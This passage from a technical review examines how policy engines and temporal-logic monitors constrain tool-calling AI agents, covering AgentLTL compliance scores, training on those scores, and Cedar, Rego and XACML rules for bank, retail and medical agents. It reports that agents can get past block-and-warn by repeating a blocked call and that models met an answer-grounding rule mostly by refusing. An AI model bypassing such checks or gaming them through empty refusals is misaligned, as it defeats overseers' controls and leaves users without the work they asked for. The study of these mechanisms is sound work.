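| InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ) | calls to these tools occur in this order, possibly with others in between |
| BranchCalled(t, u) | the agent calls t and never calls u |
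| WithinSteps(t, u, k) | a call to u comes at most k steps after the first call to t |

Policy writers can add their own predicates as ordinary functions. Variables range over finite lists of values from the trace, such as all the files an agent has read, and the program checks a copy of the formula for each value.

For the bank, WithinSteps(`file_dispute`, `notify_customer`, 5) expresses the five-call deadline, but only for the first dispute. The formula is also false if the agent never files a dispute, so the rule has to start with "if the agent calls `file_dispute`". AgentLTL has no built-in way to express 24 hours, because its trace records positions, not times.

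The appendix defines the ready-made predicates over the whole trace, not the current position. Taken literally, these definitions make "always (Called(`file_dispute`) → eventually Called(`notify_customer`))" true even if the only notice came before the dispute. A policy writer who wants the order to matter needs to define a predicate that tests the call at the current position.

Before a tool call runs, the program appends it to the trace so far and blocks it if any rule would then be impossible to satisfy, however the run continued. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if at least one finite trace violates it permanently. This is a weaker condition than being a safety property, which requires *every* violation to become permanent at some finite point. BranchCalled(t, u) is enforceable but is not a safety property. A call to u violates it permanently, so the program can block that call,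 but if the agent never calls t, the violation appears only when the run is over.

The score after the run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A run that breaks no rules scores 1. The weights are a matter of choice, and the experiments give weight 4 to a rule about the overall order of calls and weight 1 to a rule about a call's exact arguments. So an early arithmetic mistake that makes all later arguments wrong doesn't ruin the score of an agent that followed the procedure.

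### Seven models under three settings

Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on twelve *templates*, which are procedures with loops, branches and lists. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends each to one of two tools depending on whether it is even, and adds up the results. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have names such as `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. Each template has five levels of difficulty, and the correct traces contain 2 to 50 calls.

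Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- In the *baseline*, nothing interferes with the agent, and the program scores the finished trace.
- Under *block-and-warn*, the program blocks a violating call and warns the agent. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- Under *soft-block*, the program also blocks violating calls, but it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

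The average compliance scores were:

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

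Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block, with its forced termination, was the worst setting for four of the seven models. Their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Soft-block scored lower than block-and-warn for six of the seven.

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the poor results to agents losing the chance to recover from their mistakes. The rules also matter, because many of them require calls, and ending a run turns every call the agent still owed into a violation. Halting an agent can make it break a duty, though not a prohibition. At the bank, ending the session after the third violation could leave a dispute on file with no notice sent to the customer. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

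Block-and-warn also has a weakness, because an agent can get past the block by repeating its request. Agents rarely did this in these tests, but a bank is unlikely to want a second identical request to override the VERIFICATION RULE.

Correct answers were a poor guide to compliance. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next had a much higher compliance score but answered only 43% correctly.

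Another experiment tested whether answers came from tool results, using the rule that every name, path or number in the final answer must appear in some tool's output. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 software projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. A stricter prompt produced more answers that passed, but for the two larger models, most of the additional passing answers were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they contain no names to check.

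### Training on the score

An engine cannot enforce an open-ended duty during a run, but the compliance score calculated afterwards includes it, so training on that score can teach a model to fulfil such duties. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 300 examples with three to seven calls each. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and the correctness of the answer and similarity to the correct trace made up a quarter each.

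| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Procedures absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model had stopped calling tools repeatedly without making progress. The gains on new procedures and new tool names suggest that it learned something about following instructions in order, rather than memorising sequences. It still failed every task in the template that combines nested loops with branching. The reward mixed three measures, so the results do not show how much the compliance score alone contributed. They also do not show how a larger model would respond.

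Training makes a missed notice less likely but does not rule it out. A guarantee requires a program other than the model that can send the notice.

### Attaching the duty to the permission

Dogwood cannot yet express such duties. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's makers list liveness properties, which assert "what must eventually happen", as future work. Adding them to the language would not be enough, because Amazon's gateway evaluates policies only when a request arrives. The service also limits history to 24 hours, so the filing of the dispute would drop out of the record just as the notice became overdue.

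XACML, an older authorization language that the standards body OASIS maintains, lets a rule attach an *obligation* to its decision. An obligation is an action that the host program must carry out. In one of the standard's examples, a doctor may write to a patient's medical record provided the patient gets an email about it. The policy engine returns "permit" together with the obligation to send the email. The host must refuse access unless it understands the obligation and can fulfil it. A rule can also attach *advice*, which the host may ignore.

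The duty therefore passes from the person or agent making the request to the host program. This solves the bank's problem of the closed chat, because the host keeps running after the customer leaves. The obligation should be to schedule a notice, which the host sends after the filing succeeds unless the agent sends one first. The host can't send the notice as the obligation itself because, in the standard's description, it fulfils its obligations before it grants access, when the dispute has no case number.

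XACML doesn't define what any obligation means, so the policy writer and the host's developers have to agree on the meaning. The engine also doesn't check later whether the host carried out the obligation. A monitor with the MFOTL formula could check this and alert staff if the notice has not gone out in time.

The bank could get the same effect with the languages it already uses. A Rego policy can return any JSON data, including a list of duties along with its decision. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the host would need its own table of which permitted calls create which duties.

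## How much of a real policy document needs more than a single-request check

The SIZE RULE is the only one of the bank's six rules that can always be checked using only the current request. But the six are invented examples of different kinds of rule, so they don't show how common each kind is. If most real rules resembled the SIZE RULE, a bank could reasonably do without a temporal language.

### Three policies and six kinds of check

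*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. In 49 of them, the agent gets no safety rules. Another 19 give only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", and just seven contain rules specific enough to check.

They then analysed three policies in detail. Two came from benchmarks: the airline policy of τ²-Bench and the policy for an in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench. The third was for MedAgentBench, whose agent works with electronic medical records and had no safety policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements for it from a description of the assistant and its tools, and an automated hazard analysis supplied 38 more.

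Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements by hand. They set aside statements of fact and requirements that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil, which left 126. For each of these, they judged whether ordinary program code could enforce it with one or more of six mechanisms:

- *API validation* checks a tool call's arguments, often against a database.
- *Schema constraints* reject output in the wrong format.
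- *User confirmation* makes the program, not the model, ask the user before an action.
- *Response templates* replace the model's text with a fixed message.
- *Temporal logic* restricts the order of tool calls.
- *Information-flow control* restricts where data can go.

| | Airline | Car | Medical records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysed | 51 | 18 | 57 | 126 |
| Enforceable by code | 42 | 17 | 34 | 93 |
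| Share of enforceable ones that API validation covers alone | 81% | 65% | 47% | 66% |
| Need temporal logic or information-flow control | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raise the share of requirements covered from 66% to 95%. The five remaining requirements are also simple. For example, one blocks all other tools until `authenticate_user` succeeds, which an engine can enforce by storing one bit. Hong and colleagues conclude that agents rarely need the more sophisticated mechanisms.

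That conclusion is fair for engineering effort, but it understates how many requirements depend on earlier events. User confirmation counts as a simple check, although "ask before cancelling" is a prerequisite rule. The program can ask at the moment of the call instead of searching a history, but the confirmation must still come before the cancellation.

Some API validation also checks an extra argument instead of the history. The original `cancel_ticket` tool takes only a ticket number. The guarded version also takes a user ID and compares it with the ticket's owner. The model has to supply that ID from earlier in the conversation, so if it copied the owner's ID from the ticket record instead, the check would pass even if the customer were someone else. Comparing the owner with the user recorded at login would prevent this, but that requires correlating the request with an earlier event.

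Hong and colleagues also classify some ordering rules as unenforceable, such as one that the airline agent must obtain the user's details before the trip's. LTLf can easily express that order, but enforcing it is difficult because the agent may obtain the details in conversation, where no tool call marks either step.

The paper acknowledges that its sample is small, that a language model wrote most of the medical policy, and that benchmark rules may reflect researchers' interests more than those of companies. It treats the 74% of requirements that code can enforce as a lower bound, because its list of mechanisms may be incomplete.

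The experiment supports using such checks where they apply. With the airline rules only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke an enforceable requirement in 20% of tasks. The checks reduced this to zero by design, and task completion hardly changed (70% compared with 68%). In the car benchmark, task completion rose from 59% to 72%.

### The medical policy in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues translated the same medical policy into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rules, and Cedar's own tools checked them for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema and contradictions. Another model judged whether the rules matched the English. The system returned any problems to Gemini for another attempt. For comparison with Hong and colleagues' checks, Claude Opus 4.7 also transcribed constraints from their tool code. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the finished policy.

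The policy blocked at least one call in 82% of the adversarial runs with ordinary tools and no other safeguards. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to their policy's broad coverage, since Hong and colleagues implemented only 23 of the 88 requirements. But the policy also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent with a legitimate task tried to write to a medical record. A replay cannot show whether the agent would have corrected itself after a refusal and finished the task.

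Some of those refusals had little to do with the English policy. One rule from the tool code allows only "stat" (urgent) as the priority for a service request, and it fired 280 times. Another rule forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. Together they prevent the agent from marking a routine request as routine.

Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar's lack of state is a limitation for work that depends on the order of actions or on persistent context, and they leave temporal rules and access to the agent's history for future work. Yet of their 39 published `forbid` rules, 19 come from the English policy, and 12 of those already depend on history, using facts that the host program works out from earlier events. Six of the 12 concern earlier tool calls, such as whether the last one failed, and the other six concern the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed an allergy check.

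The Cedar part of such a rule is often trivial. For example, a rule against duplicate records tests whether `current_call_is_duplicate` is true, and the host's code determines what counts as a duplicate. The host also has to extract values from nested lists, because Cedar cannot select a list's first item. A Rego policy could extract those values itself.

The same English document therefore looks mostly stateless in one study and mostly history-dependent in the other. Hong and colleagues counted the mechanisms a developer would need, while the Cedar rules show what information each decision uses.

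The lack of a suitable event can also change a rule's meaning. The English policy tells the agent to confirm whether the user wants a duplicate entry, but the recorded runs contained no event for that confirmation, so the Cedar rule refuses every duplicate. Another requirement is to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule blocks every call while the latest tool result is an error. If only a successful call clears that flag, the agent is stuck for the rest of the session. With an event for the report, a temporal rule could lift the block as soon as the agent had told the user:

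call → ¬(¬reported since tool_error)

### Sorting the τ-bench retail policy

The retail policy of τ-bench, which Kamath and colleagues reprint in full, was written by people for a customer-service agent much like the bank's. It has 36 clauses, counting repeated rules once and excluding facts about the shop and descriptions of what the tools do. The sorting below is this reference's own, and it assumes that the engine can read the shop's database and that the host records a customer's confirmation as an event.

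| Weakest check that suffices | Number | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 9 | one tool call at a time; no reply alongside a call; changes only to address, payment method or item options; permitted reason for cancelling; a single payment method; different option and a payment method given (modifying and exchanging items) |
| Request and database | 14 | correct order status (cancelling, modifying, returning, exchanging); items changed only once; new payment method differs from the old; refund to a permitted method; enough gift-card balance (three kinds of change); new item available and of the same product (modifying and exchanging items) |
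| Earlier event | 1 | authenticate the customer first |
| Earlier event with matching data | 8 | one customer per conversation; customer confirms the action; look up the order first (four kinds of action); ask whether the list of items is complete (modifying and exchanging items) |
| Count or sum of earlier events | 0 | |
| Later duty | 0 | |
| None | 4 | no invented information; no subjective advice; transfer to a human only when necessary; transfer whenever necessary |

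An engine can decide 23 of the 36 clauses (64%) without a record of earlier events, but it needs such a record for nine others. The reasoning for eight of the clauses follows.

**Permitted reason for cancelling.** The reason must be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". It is an argument of the call, so a stateless policy can compare it with those two phrases. This doesn't establish that the reason is true, but the policy document doesn't require the agent to investigate.

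To enforce the rule that only pending orders can be cancelled, the engine needs the order's status. The request contains the order number but not the status, which the host can look up and put in the context. The check doesn't depend on how the order reached that status.

An engine doesn't need a record of past requests to enforce the rule that **an order's items can be changed only once**. After the first change, the shop's software sets the order's status to a value that starts with "pending" and indicates that the items have changed. An engine that requires the status to be exactly "pending" will therefore refuse a second change, but one that only checks whether the status contains "pending" will allow it. FORGE, the engine with the event graph, used a separate flag for each order instead.

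**Refund to a permitted method.** The money must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, both of which can be looked up in the database. Kamath and colleagues' rule accepts the original method or any payment ID that contains the text `gift_card`. They call this a faithful translation, but the rule does not check that the card exists, so only the refund tool could catch a gift card ID that the agent invented.

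**Authenticating the customer.** The database shows who placed an order but not who is talking to the agent. The engine therefore needs an earlier event, a successful search for the customer by email or by name and postcode. The formula "once user_found" is enough for this clause but not for the next one.

**One customer per conversation.** The order's owner must match the customer found earlier, as in Kamath and colleagues' rule for opening an order. But if the agent has found two customers in the same conversation, that rule lets it open both customers' orders. To limit the conversation to the first customer, the rule has to be

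act(o) ∧ owner(o, u) → once (found(u) ∧ ¬previous once ∃u′ found(u′))

The part in the outer brackets is true at the moment the agent found u, provided it had not found anybody before.

The customer must confirm the specific action that the agent takes. Kamath and colleagues represent this confirmation as a call to `action_confirmed` with the action's name and an ID. This is enough for cancelling a whole order. For a return, the confirmation would also have to list the items and the refund method, or a "yes" to returning a mouse could permit the return of a laptop from the same order.

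**Transferring to a human.** The agent must transfer the customer if, and only if, it cannot handle the request. The "if" part would be a future duty, written always (out_of_scope → eventually transfer). But no event shows that a request is out of scope, because judging that requires understanding what the customer wants.

Different assumptions would change the tally. If the engine reads the order's status itself, the four clauses about looking up the order first may be unnecessary, which would leave five history-dependent clauses out of 32. If the host did not record confirmations, three of the eight clauses with matching data would move to "none".

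The number of clauses is also a poor measure of their importance. Authentication applies to almost every call and confirmation to every change, whereas the rule about cancellation reasons affects one tool. In seven of Kamath and colleagues' 17 adversarial retail tasks, the customer tries to act on someone else's order or without valid identification. The engine needs the earlier customer search to stop these. It could stop the other ten, such as attempts to cancel a delivered order, using only the request and the database.

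τ-bench's airline policy contains other rules that only appear to need history. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but the reservation includes the time of booking. A customer may pay with at most three gift cards, but all the cards are in one request, so Rego can count them. One rule does depend on an earlier action: the agent may offer a certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the reservation.

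### Rules that none of the languages can enforce

AWS describes four groups of rules that its English-to-Dogwood tool sets aside before translation. Otherwise, a rule that Dogwood cannot express might become a valid policy that enforces the wrong thing.

| Problem | AWS's example | What the engine would need |
|---|---|---|
| The rule calls for judgment | act in the customer's best financial interest | a condition that a program can test |
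| It asks for a change, not a verdict | remove Social Security numbers before storing a note | the power to alter a call |
| The language lacks the vocabulary | no wire transfers at weekends or on federal holidays | a weekday function and a list of dates |
| It reaches beyond the session | ten transfers a day over all of a customer's sessions | a shared record |

A more expressive temporal logic would not solve any of these problems by itself. The weekend rule, for example, needs only a field such as `is_business_day` that the host supplies.

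A policy engine can check some rules that require judgment, because a classifier can turn some questions about meaning into numbers. Dogwood can call one of Amazon's content checks from inside a policy. In AWS's example, the engine blocks a dispute from being filed if the check's confidence that the description contains a Social Security number is at least 0.2, the default threshold. The engine compares the two numbers exactly, but its decision still depends on how reliable the classifier is.

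Some rules become enforceable if the policy writer replaces them with a different rule. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but it would refuse a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

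Two of the retail clauses that no language captures, those on invented information and subjective advice, concern what the agent writes to the customer. Ordinary replies do not pass through the tool gateway, so even a perfect classifier there would never receive them. The shop would have to check replies as well as tool calls, or send replies through a tool.

A richer logic would let the bank write rules outside AWS's four groups, such as rules about long chains of transfers or future duties. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap also includes rules for handoffs and locks between agents.

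### What short benchmark tasks leave out

The retail policy has no rate limit, spending cap or deadline. That may be because shops seldom need them, or because each benchmark task is one short conversation with one customer. A limit of three refunds an hour, for example, would hardly ever matter in such a task.

The medical policy offers some support for this explanation. It was not written to fit a set of test conversations, and it is the only one of the three policies with requirements for which Hong and colleagues wanted temporal logic or information-flow control. There are five of these, or 15% of its enforceable requirements. But this is one policy, written largely by a language model, and medical work may simply involve more such rules.

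Vendors' examples, by contrast, probably overstate the share of rules that depend on earlier events. AWS translates six rules from its fictional bank's policy document, and four of them depend on earlier events. AWS wrote the article to demonstrate a product that can enforce such rules, so four in six should not be taken as typical.

Real companies probably also have many single-request rules, however long their agents run, because business software already summarises the past in fields such as order statuses, account balances and booking times. A rule about the past needs a temporal language only if no such field contains the answer, for example when the rule depends on who the person in the current conversation is.

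τ-bench's airline policy sets the value of a compensation certificate at $50 or $100 per passenger but does not limit how many certificates a customer can collect. An airline that ran the agent for a year would probably want such a limit, and an engine would have to count certificates across all of the customer's conversations to enforce it.
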